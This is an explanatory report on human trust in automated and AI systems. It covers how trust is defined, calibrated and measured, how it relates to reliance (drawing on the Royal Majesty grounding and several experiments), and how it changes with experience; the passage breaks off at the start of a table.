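# Trust in Autonomous Systems: How It Is Measured, Designed For, and Linked to Adoption and Safety

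## What trust in an autonomous system is, and how it goes wrong

Trust in an autonomous system is a person's attitude that the system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. This definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. The review defines automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Trust in automation is studied in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines. People who use or supervise an autopilot, a driving aid or diagnostic software usually cannot check everything it does, so trust guides their decision about when to leave it alone.

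### A cruise ship and a paper mill

At noon on 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot took the ship's position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna separated, according to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to recognise the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current while the displays still showed the ship on its planned track. At about 22:25 on 10 June the ship ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.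 The NTSB says the crew failed to notice the problem for more than 34 hours, effectively the whole voyage; Lee and See, who use the same accident as an example, give 24.

The first warnings were easy to miss. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console. It chirped for one second and then showed two abbreviations in small characters, and the installer had never connected its external alarm. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the chart always matched the screen. Another alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's dead reckoning and would have sounded at a difference of 200 metres, but once both devices were dead reckoning from the same speed and compass inputs, their positions barely differed. Loran-C, an independent radio system, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding.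 The second officer had not consulted it, because he regarded it as a backup for when the GPS failed.

There were stronger warnings on the last evening. The chief officer assumed a radar echo was the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes, but he never saw the buoy. The second officer didn't see the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead.

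The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, but it also named the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's inaction. It was cautious about the officers' trust, writing that they "may have believed" that three and a half years of good performance had made a second source of position unnecessary. Investigators inferred that belief, which nobody had measured, from the officers' actions and testimony.

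Writers usually present the paper mills as the opposite case. For her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, Shoshana Zuboff studied three of them as computer control was moving operators off the floor and into control rooms. One operator, whom Lee and See quote, had judged a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and he was uneasy away from "these sights and smells". *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, a critical review of the book, recounts workers' doubts about what the symbols on their screens meant and what pressing a button did. Some operators rejected the automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit of automation.

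Some workers also trusted the machine too much. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, another review of Zuboff's book, describes some workers who depended on a machine they did not trust, and others who relied on it so completely that they missed real problems on the floor unless a screen showed them.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or following its advice. A worker can rely on a machine without trusting it. Trustworthiness is the system's actual capability and reliability for a given task and setting, whatever anyone believes about it.

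Lee and See connect the first two with a chain borrowed from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. A ship's officer who sees accurate positions month after month might come to believe that the GPS is accurate. He then comes to feel that it will get the ship home, which is trust. He intends to navigate by it, and he plots the position it gives without checking anything else, which is reliance. Any of these links can break. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on.

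Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. The most widely cited definition when Lee and See wrote, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), makes it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is an intention. Others define trust as the act of taking the risk. Lee and See object that such definitions confuse trust with other things that affect behaviour, such as workload and self-confidence. An overworked officer who leaves the autopilot on because he has no hands free would count as trusting it. The objection seems right, but if trust is an attitude, researchers can't observe it directly in what people do.

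In Lee and See's full model, the chain from belief to attitude, intention and act forms a feedback loop. Relying on a system gives a person experience of it, usually through a display, and that experience changes their beliefs. Context also affects each step. Reputation and gossip shape beliefs, while culture, organisation and a general disposition to trust shape the attitude. Perceived risk and the effort of engaging the system affect the intention, and lack of time can prevent the act.

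Lee and See describe three processes that turn beliefs into trust. People can reason from evidence, judge by category or rule (engineers can be trusted, so this engineer can), and respond by feeling. Lee and See think feeling has the greatest influence. Much of their support for this is indirect, including studies of patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who could still reason but chose badly in a gambling task. These studies show that emotion affects decisions under risk, but Lee and See say only that it "may be" critical to relying on automation.

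### When trust and capability do not match

Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, introduced the field's terms for two errors of behaviour. Misuse is relying on a system when one should not, and disuse is rejecting it when it would help. The corresponding errors of attitude are overtrust, which is more trust than the system's trustworthiness warrants, and undertrust, which is less trust than it warrants and which Lee and See call "distrust". Overtrust can lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but as the mill workers show, the attitude and the behaviour do not always occur together.

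Lee and See use three terms to describe the match between trust and trustworthiness. Calibration is how closely trust matches trustworthiness. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes different levels of capability. Specificity is the extent to which trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system.

In an invented example, a hospital robot carries supplies, and half its trips run along corridors and half involve a lift. It completes 98 of 100 corridor trips without help, but only 70 of 100 lift trips. Four nurses each estimate how many trips in 100 it will complete. Strictly, an estimate is a belief and not the attitude of trust itself, but it puts trust and capability on one scale. Each nurse sends the robot off alone if the estimate is 80 or more, which we assume is a sensible cut-off, and otherwise walks beside it.

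| Nurse | Corridor trips (truth: 98) | Lift trips (truth: 70) | What is wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 84 | No functional specificity: one level of trust for the whole robot | Misuse at the lifts |
| B | 86 | 82 | Poor resolution: a real gap of 28 shrinks to 4 | Misuse at the lifts |
| C | 78 | 50 | Poor calibration: undertrust of 20 in both modes | Disuse in the corridors |
| D | 98 | 70 | Nothing | Appropriate reliance |

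Specificity also applies over time. Suppose a lift sensor breaks and the success rate at the lifts drops to 30 until someone repairs it. Nurse D, who still expects 70 that afternoon, has good functional specificity but poor temporal specificity.

If someone asked the nurses for a single figure covering all the robot's trips, A, B and D would each say 84, which is the robot's true average. All three would look perfectly calibrated on that question, even though two of them are sending the robot alone into lifts, where it fails 30 times in 100.

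The Royal Majesty's receiver was a two-mode system of this kind. High trust in it was reasonable only while it had satellite signals, but it displayed positions in the same size and format when it was dead reckoning. The two warning abbreviations had also appeared many times during brief, harmless losses of signal, so the officers may have learned to ignore them. People can judge how far to trust a system better when it gives them evidence of how it is performing. Lee and See report that in simulated process plants, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones.

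### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information that trust is based on into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including its record, reliability and ability at the task. Process is how it works, including whether its methods suit the situation and whether the user can understand them. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended the present use.

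The officers on the Royal Majesty knew a lot about the receiver's performance, which had been excellent, but little about its process or purpose. The NTSB found that, with the possible exception of the navigator, none of them seemed fully proficient with the system, and it cited their ignorance of what the receiver could do in dead-reckoning mode. The manufacturer had designed the receiver in the 1980s as a stand-alone device, before the satellite network was complete, when falling back on dead reckoning made sense. That feature became a hazard when the receiver was connected to an autopilot that could not recognise the fallback.

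People also infer one basis from another, for instance by guessing at the method from the results. Lee and See argue that trust with several bases is sturdier than trust with one, though the research they cite for this concerns relationships between people. The analogy with people is weakest for purpose. Between people, purpose means goodwill, which a machine doesn't have, so the user can judge only the intention of its designers. The bases also don't develop in a fixed order. According to an early proposal, trust in machines begins with predictability and ends in faith, as it often does between partners, but in a later experiment, operators who had read a description of the system's purpose started with faith.

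### Automation bias and complacency

Two further terms describe failures to check a system properly. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking for oneself, even against contrary evidence. Complacency is monitoring a system less than its failure rate and the stakes call for. The ship's officers showed both before the grounding. They were complacent in that nobody deliberately compared the GPS with Loran-C during the voyage. The second officer then showed automation bias when he went by the map on his screen even though the lookouts had reported lights that did not belong there. The NTSB wrote that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

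Complacency is hard to prove because doing so requires a standard for how much monitoring is enough. In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to watch the automation caught almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks caught far fewer. The findings were the same when researchers repeated the work once with highly experienced pilots and once with infrequent faults. The people with other tasks may have trusted the automation too much, or they may have sensibly divided their attention between a system that seldom failed and work that needed them. Complacency is also not simply a trait of trusting people. In one study, when the system's reliability was constant, participants who scored high on a questionnaire meant to detect complacency noticed 53.4% of failures, while low scorers noticed 18.7%.

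### From process control to AI

The idea of trust in automation came from work on factories and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983) described an irony in process control. Designers who think the human operator unreliable automate the work, then expect the same operator to take over in abnormal conditions. Thomas Sheridan had already suggested that trust might govern how people relate to automation as it governs how they relate to each other, and in the late 1980s Bonnie Muir began to study it in those terms. In the 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray tracked operators' trust through faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing on misuse and disuse, warned that large differences between individuals make the use of automation hard to predict. Lee and See published their review in 2004. Researchers now apply the same terms to partly automated cars, clinical AI and software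 agents. An AI system that accepts almost any request has no short list of controllers with separate jobs, as a pasteurisation plant does, so it is harder to say what a user's trust should be specific to.

### What measuring and engineering trust would take

Lee and See say that trust "can be measured consistently", but by their own definitions consistency is necessary and not enough. A measure has to capture the attitude separately from the behaviour, or it will also record workload and habit. It has to refer to a particular function and moment, or it will give nurses A and D the same score. Showing whether trust is right also requires an independent test of the system's trustworthiness, done in the conditions of actual use and scored on a scale that allows comparison.

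Engineering trust takes more than raising it, which is often easy. In one study that Lee and See cite, adding a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, though its contents were unchanged. Their advice is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", so a successful design has to lower trust where the system is weak and raise it where the system is strong. The change in trust then has to affect how much people rely on the system, and that effect has to last once they are used to it.

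Better outcomes alone would not show that trust had changed. After the Royal Majesty ran aground, the NTSB called for bridge systems that compare independent position receivers, and for alarms that sound until someone silences them. Either measure might have prevented the grounding without changing how much the officers trusted their GPS.

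## Why trust does not always decide reliance

Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Whether someone who trusts a system also relies on it depends on how well they think they could do the job themselves, what other work they have, how much effort and time it takes to engage the system, what they stand to lose, and whether they have a choice.

### Trust against self-confidence

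In a study published in 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray examined the effect of self-confidence in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee's 1992 dissertation on the same research, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments. The plant had three automatic controllers, and operators could replace any of them with manual control. Over many trials, some with faults, operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand, while the researchers recorded how much the operators used each controller.

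Operators generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and otherwise took manual control. Suppose one operator rates her trust at 7 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 8, while another rates his at 5 and 3. She will tend to work manually and he will tend to use the automation, although she trusts it more than he does.

Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model to the ratings. In outline it was:

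use now = a × (use on the last trial) + b × (trust − self-confidence) + c × (the operator's own bias) + error

The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use, depending on the controller. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results and showed that the individual biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation. These percentages describe the whole model rather than the effect of trust alone, although people often take them as evidence that trust has a strong effect. If operators seldom change the settings, their use is easy to predict from the previous trial, however much or little they trust the controller.

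More recent experiments support the idea that reliance depends on how much people trust the automation relative to their confidence in themselves. In the experiments in Patton (2023), *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, participants either managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task or picked out hostile ships. They tended to use the automation more when they trusted it more and were less confident in themselves. Making the warehouse task harder did not increase use, but it did not lower participants' self-confidence either.

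Self-confidence can be mistaken. Patton cites a 1995 study by Victor Riley that found no correlation between how accurately people worked by hand and how much they used automation. She also cites work by Moray and colleagues in which operators felt more confident if they had done the task manually before trying the automation. A person can therefore trust a system the right amount and still reject it because they overrate their own ability, a problem that correcting their trust would not fix.

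### Workload, effort and time

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 US Army aviators on a simulator with four simultaneous tasks. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes and could hand any task to the automation at any time. A prompt suggested automation when performance dropped. The aviators filled out a questionnaire on their general propensity to trust technology before the trials, and one on their trust in this system after each trial.

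Neither score predicted how much the aviators used the automation, but the type of task did. They handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they were busier. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they didn't. Raising the automation's reliability from 70% to 90% made no detectable difference to its use. The effects of task and workload were large enough to detect with 17 people, but a weak link with trust can't be ruled out, since reliably detecting a between-person correlation of .15 would take about 350.

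Higher workload doesn't always increase reliance, because engaging a system also takes effort. Lee and See cite Alex Kirlik's 1993 analysis of cases where that effort outweighs the benefit of the automation, so even someone who trusts it can sensibly leave it off. Patton describes experiments in which people who could choose between several levels of automation tended to pick one and stay with it. In another experiment, participants with seven hours of training switched levels more often than newcomers, partly because switching had become easier for them.

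Time pressure can also reduce or increase reliance. It can keep a driver from switching on an aid she trusts, or lead a doctor with two minutes for a case to accept a recommendation he would have liked to check.

### Stakes and the lack of a choice

As defined here, trust matters only when a person could be harmed. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* reviews the theory and the limited experimental work, and reports that both the presence of risk and people's perception of it affect whether they act as if they trust automation. Higher stakes give people a reason to check a system they trust, but also to use one they doubt if the alternative looks worse. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* reports that people's reliance did not consistently fall when their stated trust did.

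Some people rely on a system they distrust because they have no real alternative. An employer may require the software, or there may be nobody to do the job by hand. Patton points out that an operator in this position may keep checking the system, which adds stress and takes attention from other work. The operator's recorded use would look the same as that of a colleague who trusts the system.

Even where people are formally free to choose, they may avoid the alternative for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study with students, found that participants trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They criticised AI systems for hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. The researchers attribute the students' reliance on AI to social barriers that they faced when approaching a human expert but not when using an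 AI system. Interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but they give a plausible reason for it that a trust questionnaire would miss.

### False alarms and misses

Many automated systems watch for a problem and alert someone when they detect one. That person must decide whether to act on an alert and whether to assume that all is well when there is none. Following Joachim Meyer, alarm researchers call acting on alerts "compliance" and depending on silence "reliance". This report uses "reliance" more broadly.

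False alarms and misses affect these decisions differently. People learn from false alarms that an alert often means nothing, so they respond late or not at all (the "cry wolf" effect). Patton notes, citing a 2007 experiment by Stephen Dixon and colleagues, that after misses people check the raw data more often even when no alert has sounded, because silence may hide a problem.

Two hypothetical leak detectors show why one trust score can't cover both decisions. Each makes 100 checks, and a leak is present in 20 of them.

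| | Detector A: false alarms | Detector B: misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 30, of which 20 are right | 10, all right |
| Silences | 70, all right | 90, of which 80 are right |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| What the user should learn | Verify alerts, depend on silence | Act on alerts, keep checking during silence |

A user who trusts both detectors "90%" knows how often they are right overall, but not when to check them. This is the specificity problem again, except that here the trust is in a type of output rather than in a function such as using a lift.

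People do not fully separate the decision to respond to an alert from the decision to depend on the system's silence. In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 32 students tracked a target while monitoring a system. Misses seemed to affect only how much participants depended on silence. False alarms reduced both their response to alerts and their dependence on silence, and harmed overall performance more than misses did. This may be because a false alarm is easy to notice, while someone who is not checking may never notice a miss. Designers often accept extra false alarms because a miss is more dangerous. That choice is harder to defend if the false alarms also lead people to ignore real alerts.

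### Divided attention and complacency

People can stop watching a system because they are busy as well as because they trust it too much, so apparent complacency is not always a sign of excessive trust. Suppose two operators trust a system equally, and its warning light stays on for 10 seconds. The operator with nothing else to do looks at the light every five seconds and always sees the warning. The operator with three other tasks looks every 40 seconds and sees the warning about one time in four.

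On this account, complacency comes from how people divide limited attention. When an automated task rarely goes wrong, checking it usually reveals nothing new, while manual tasks constantly need action, so people check the automation less and less. This would explain why people who also had other tasks missed so many failures in the experiments that Lee and See review.

Evidence on where people look supports both explanations. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators more often checked the controllers they distrusted. Patton found that people who trusted automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −.31, but this average comes from only three correlations in two studies, with 35 and six participants. She excluded another study, with a correlation of +.35, in which people had to click to see more information, which takes more effort than a glance.

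The results of other experiments in Patton's review are hard to explain by trust alone. Zhang and Yang (2017) found that people looked at an automated task less as their workload rose, although their trust did not change. Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) found that under higher workload people trusted the automation less but also looked at it less. If trust controlled attention, their lower trust should have made them look more.

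The right remedy for over-reliance depends on its cause. A warning not to trust the system too much may help an operator who is overconfident in it, but it does little for one whose other tasks leave no time to check the system. That operator needs less work or an alert that is harder to miss.

### The evacuation experiment

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) reported one of the best-known cases of people relying on a machine after seeing it fail. A robot guided 26 participants, one at a time, to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly, for example by first going into the wrong room and circling there. While each participant was inside the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the participant came out, the robot was pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back, away from the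 marked door they had come in by.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had watched it make mistakes minutes earlier. The researchers then ran smaller exploratory tests with other kinds of failure. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

The researchers interpreted this as overtrust. They suggested that the robot had become an authority figure in the emergency, and noted that in their earlier computer simulations people had tended not to follow a robot that had made mistakes. Other readings fit the same behaviour:

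- Participants may have trusted the robot for this job in particular. It carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, and being poor at finding a meeting room does not prove that it doesn't know the fire exits.
- They may have had little trust in it but seen no time to think of anything better. In smoke, a lit robot pointing somewhere is the easiest instruction to follow.
- They may have trusted the researchers. A volunteer in a university building can reasonably assume that nobody will send them into real danger, even if the alarm startles them.

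The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, partly because every participant followed the robot. The robot's mistakes may have lowered trust in half the participants without changing what any of them did. A useful comparison would be a plain illuminated arrow pointing to the same exit. If everyone followed the arrow too, the original result would be weak evidence about trust in robots. It would still be a warning to designers of emergency equipment, because people may follow a faulty guide for any of these reasons. But only some of the explanations imply that lowering participants' trust beforehand would have stopped them from following the robot.

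### How closely trust and reliance correlate

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance (which their title calls "dependence"). They found that the average correlation between the two across people was "quite low", which suggests that trust does not largely decide reliance. The first chapter of Patton's dissertation, which covers the same ground, lists 25 correlations between people's reported trust and whether they used a system or agreed with it. These range from −.23 to .71, with an average of .15, although a later passage gives .13.

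A correlation of .15 means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in reliance. If both measures follow a bell curve, then in a random pair of people from such a study, the one who trusts the system more will also rely on it more about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if trust and reliance were unrelated.

The 25 correlations behind the average vary widely. Eight are negative, and the highest, .71, comes from an experiment with six people. Several studies contribute more than one correlation from the same participants, and one reported only its significant result, which Patton thinks may have skewed the average slightly. More studies could change the average, but it would have to be much higher before a trust score could substitute for a record of what people do.

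A low correlation between trust and reliance across people also doesn't show that trust has no effect on an individual's reliance. People differ in self-confidence, workload and how they use a rating scale, and these differences weaken the correlation even if each person relies on the system more as their own trust grows. In the pasteurisation studies, for example, Patton's table gives three slightly negative correlations from an earlier study of 18 operators by Lee and Moray (1992), so the more trusting operators tended to use the automation a little less. Yet in Lee's later experiments, a model that followed each operator over time and included self-confidence predicted use well.

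Trust and reliance also tend to change together when the system itself changes. Patton and Wickens found that more reliable automation increased both, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. A company that improves its product and then surveys its users may therefore overestimate how much their behaviour has changed. General personality measures are even less useful for predicting reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI assistance.

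### Is trust the wrong target?

Some researchers conclude that the field pays too much attention to trust. One complaint is that many studies claim to measure trust when they have measured reliance. Patton found many papers that use one as a stand-in for the other, though most researchers accept that they differ. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that trust scores don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, since a person may trust a system simply because it tends to agree with them. Only 22 of their 729 search results met their criteria, which included an objective measure of whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

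*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often a user follows the AI's predictions. Its larger objection is that calibration assumes someone can say whether the AI was right. In the paper's example, a hiker in fog asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and in a storm the hiker slips and is hurt. The tool's answer about distance deserved trust, but the hiker had other things to consider, including whether to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience. Delegating the choice to an AI is only one way of dealing with uncertainty, and a trust score cannot show whether it was the right one.

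These are separate objections. Studies that confuse trust with reliance can correct this by measuring both. The hiker's problem is harder to solve, but it applies to appropriate reliance as much as to trust, because judging whether someone should have followed advice also requires knowing which choice was better. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and they do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

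The main reason for keeping the concept of trust comes from Lee and See, who argue that people need it most when a system is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. Trust then replaces supervision they can't carry out and helps them choose without working through every possibility. The low average correlation doesn't refute this, because participants in a short laboratory task usually have little to lose and may be able to judge each piece of advice for themselves. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of how competently people use generative AI, also reports that a three-item trust scale predicted whether people intended to rely on an AI system. Workload, time and the lack of an alternative can still change what they do afterwards.

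Lee and See's argument is convincing for people who are free to choose whether to use a system and cannot check its work, such as a manager deciding whether to let an AI agent handle a task overnight. It is weaker for an overloaded operator or an employee who has to use the software. But even a manager who doesn't understand a system well enough to check its work will also find it hard to tell how much trust it deserves.

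## How trust changes with experience

People who cannot check a system's work can still learn from its outcomes. A user's trust rises when a delivery robot brings the right supplies and falls when it gets stuck in the lift. Researchers call these changes in trust over repeated use "trust dynamics". Experience doesn't always bring trust into line with what a system can do.

### What trust starts from

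People have some trust in a system before they use it. It comes partly from a general disposition to trust machines and partly from what they have heard or read about the particular system. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes two military cases. One bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it promotions and Purple Hearts. Another robot, SWORD, went to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. The paper adds that some military robots are never taken out of the box, often because of a bad reputation.

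Hancock and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies and sorted the influences on trust by whether they came from the robot, the person or the setting. Some studies correlated trust with another measurement. Others were experiments that compared groups, and their effect size is the difference in average trust between the groups, measured in standard deviations (0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one).

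| Influence | Correlation with trust | Effect in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, overall | .24 (8 studies) | .67 (8 studies) |
| Robot's performance, such as reliability | .34 (5) | .71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes, such as appearance | .03 (5) | .47 (8) |
| Person | .09 (7) | −.02 (2) |
| Setting, such as the task or team | .11 (4) | .47 (5) |

Performance has the largest effect in both the correlational and experimental columns. This is encouraging for calibration, although the experimental figure comes from two studies. Robot attributes hardly correlate with trust but have a medium effect in experiments, perhaps because experimenters compare robots that differ more from each other than those in the correlational studies.

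The figures for personal characteristics are the least informative. The two experiments found effects of .01 and −.88, so the average of −.02 gives the second almost no weight. Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that personal characteristics don't matter. A later meta-analysis, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2020), found significant influences in all three categories, including the person.

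*Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, covers 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. It reports that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. Reliability was a significant predictor, but so was anthropomorphism (how human the system seems), and some predictors were unrelated to how well the AI performed.

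Hancock and colleagues pooled studies, nearly all of which measured trust once, after a session with the robot. Two people may give the same rating even though one's trust has risen and the other's has fallen, so researchers have to measure trust repeatedly to learn how it changes.

### Three regularities

From experiments that did ask repeatedly, Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, take three regularities:

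1. Trust at any moment depends strongly on what it was a moment earlier.
2. Failures usually change trust more than successes do.
3. Trust settles down as a person gains experience with the same system.

Lee and Moray's 1992 time-series model predicted operators' trust in the automation, rather than their use of it, from their previous level of trust, how well the task was going and whether the automation had failed. Because trust depended partly on its previous level, a single fault could lower it without erasing the effect of a good record.

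The model was linear, so a failure of a given size lowered trust by the same amount on the second trial as on the two-hundredth, which fits badly with the third regularity. A linear model can also predict trust below zero or above the top of the scale, and those predictions then have to be cut off at the limit.

### A model of how trust is updated

Guo and Yang built a model that has all three properties. It represents a person's trust with two running totals, α (alpha) for favourable experience and β (beta) for unfavourable experience:

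trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, w_f, to β. The model treats trust as a Beta distribution, a spread of possible values between 0 and 1, and the formula gives the mean of that distribution.

Suppose a person's trust starts at 0.50, with α = β = 50, w_s = 20 and w_f = 50. One success raises trust to 70/120, or 0.58. One failure instead lowers it to 50/150, or 0.33, a drop twice as large as the gain from a success.

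With these weights and a total of 100 in α and β, a failure changes trust more than a success does only when trust is above one third, because someone who already expects failure has little trust left to lose.

The totals also grow with each trial, so each new experience changes trust less. After 90 successes and 10 failures, α is 1,850, β is 550 and trust is 0.77. One more failure lowers trust by less than 0.02, compared with 0.17 for a failure at the start.

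### Why settled trust may still be wrong

The model also gives the level at which trust settles. If the system succeeds with a constant probability r, then after n trials it will have had about r·n successes and (1 − r)·n failures. With α₀ and β₀ as the starting values, trust is approximately:

(α₀ + r·n·w_s) / (α₀ + β₀ + r·n·w_s + (1 − r)·n·w_f)

As n grows, the starting values become too small to matter and n cancels out:

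long-run trust = r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

A system with a reliability of 0.9 succeeds nine times for every failure. If a failure counts as much as 2.5 successes, as it does here, the weighted ratio of successes to failures is 9 to 2.5, and trust settles at 0.78. The weights affect this result only through their ratio.

| Reliability | Long-run trust, failures count 2.5 times as much | Long-run trust, equal weights |
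|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

So trust can be stable without being calibrated. A person with these weights could use the 90% reliable system for years and still trust it at 0.78, because the gap comes from how they weigh the evidence. Someone who gave successes more weight than failures would settle at too high a level.

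This conclusion depends on weights of 20 and 50, which come from an illustration in Guo and Yang's paper and are not estimates for typical users, and on starting totals of 50, which are equally arbitrary. Comparing 0.78 with 0.90 also assumes that trust and reliability belong on the same scale, but someone who marks a point 78% of the way along a line from no trust to complete trust is not predicting 78 successes in 100. Giving failures more weight may also be sensible if one failure does more harm than one success does good. The person might know that the system is 90% reliable and still feel that this is not quite good enough.

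Another drawback of settled trust is that it adapts slowly when the system changes. If reliability fell from 90% to 50% after the user's first 100 trials, their trust would fall only from 0.77 to 0.66 over the next 20. A newcomer who saw just those 20 trials would have a trust level of 0.31. The experienced user's trust has poor temporal specificity, like Nurse D's after the lift sensor broke. Guo and Yang assume that the system's ability stays constant, which they list as a limitation, so their data do not show whether people adapt this slowly.

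### How well the model predicts trust

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from a 2017 experiment with simulated drones. Participants steered four drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats, and could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automatic detector told them whether there was danger, and was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. Participants did 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. The test used data from the 39 participants whose detector reported only "danger" or "no danger".

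To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang estimated plausible starting values and weights from the other 38 people. They adjusted these using the person's own ratings from the first 10 trials and one rating every 10 trials after that. The average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose to 0.085 when the person gave a rating only every 25 trials. For most participants, the fitted weight was larger for failures than for successes, consistent with the second regularity.

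Two older models had larger errors, 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a 2015 model called Optimo. But Guo and Yang had modified both to use only the detector's record of successes and failures, whereas Optimo normally also uses what the person does, such as stepping in to take control. They did not report how their model compared with simply assuming that trust stays at the person's last rating, an assumption that would work well for anyone whose trust has settled. The third regularity also came from the experiment that supplied the test data, so a model built around it was likely to fit them.

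The model also gives false alarms and misses the same weight, although people respond to them differently.

### Different people, different patterns

An average error of 0.072 hides large differences between participants. Guo and Yang grouped them according to how badly the model predicted their trust and how high that trust was on average. They found three types:

- "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the detector's performance and then settled, as the model predicts.
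- "Oscillators", whose trust kept swinging.
- "Disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low whatever happened.

The first type is partly true by definition, since the researchers used the model's accuracy to form the groups. The types are still useful because they show where the regularities don't hold. For example, a disbeliever's trust is stable from the start, but experience contributes little to that stability.

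Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three types among 130 people who used a less reliable detector (62% to 70%). Before the experiment, participants completed a survey on 28 dimensions of personality, culture, mood and attitudes, seven of which differed between the types. Disbelievers, for example, tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of the technology, while oscillators scored higher on extraversion and positive mood. Disbelievers were also the least likely to follow the detector without checking.

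Using the seven characteristics, Chung and Yang could predict a person's type with 70% accuracy. How good that is depends on the size of the largest group. If 65% of participants were Bayesian decision makers, assigning everyone to that type would be right 65% of the time. With 28 dimensions tested at the usual 5% threshold, one or two would probably differ between types by chance alone.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, grouped people differently. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated group of robots searching a large area for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the robots out to cover ground faster, or keep them close together to make detection more certain. Meanwhile, they solved subtraction problems for points. They reported each rise or fall in their trust as it happened, and if 45 seconds passed without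 a report, the simulation paused until they gave one.

Williams and colleagues used a model with one set of coefficients for periods when the robots were finding survivors faster than the supervisor might expect from their record, and another for periods when they were slower. If trust simply rose and fell symmetrically, the two sets would be the same. The researchers then grouped people by how strongly their earlier trust carried over in good and bad periods:

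| Pattern | Share of participants | How trust behaved |
|---|---|---|
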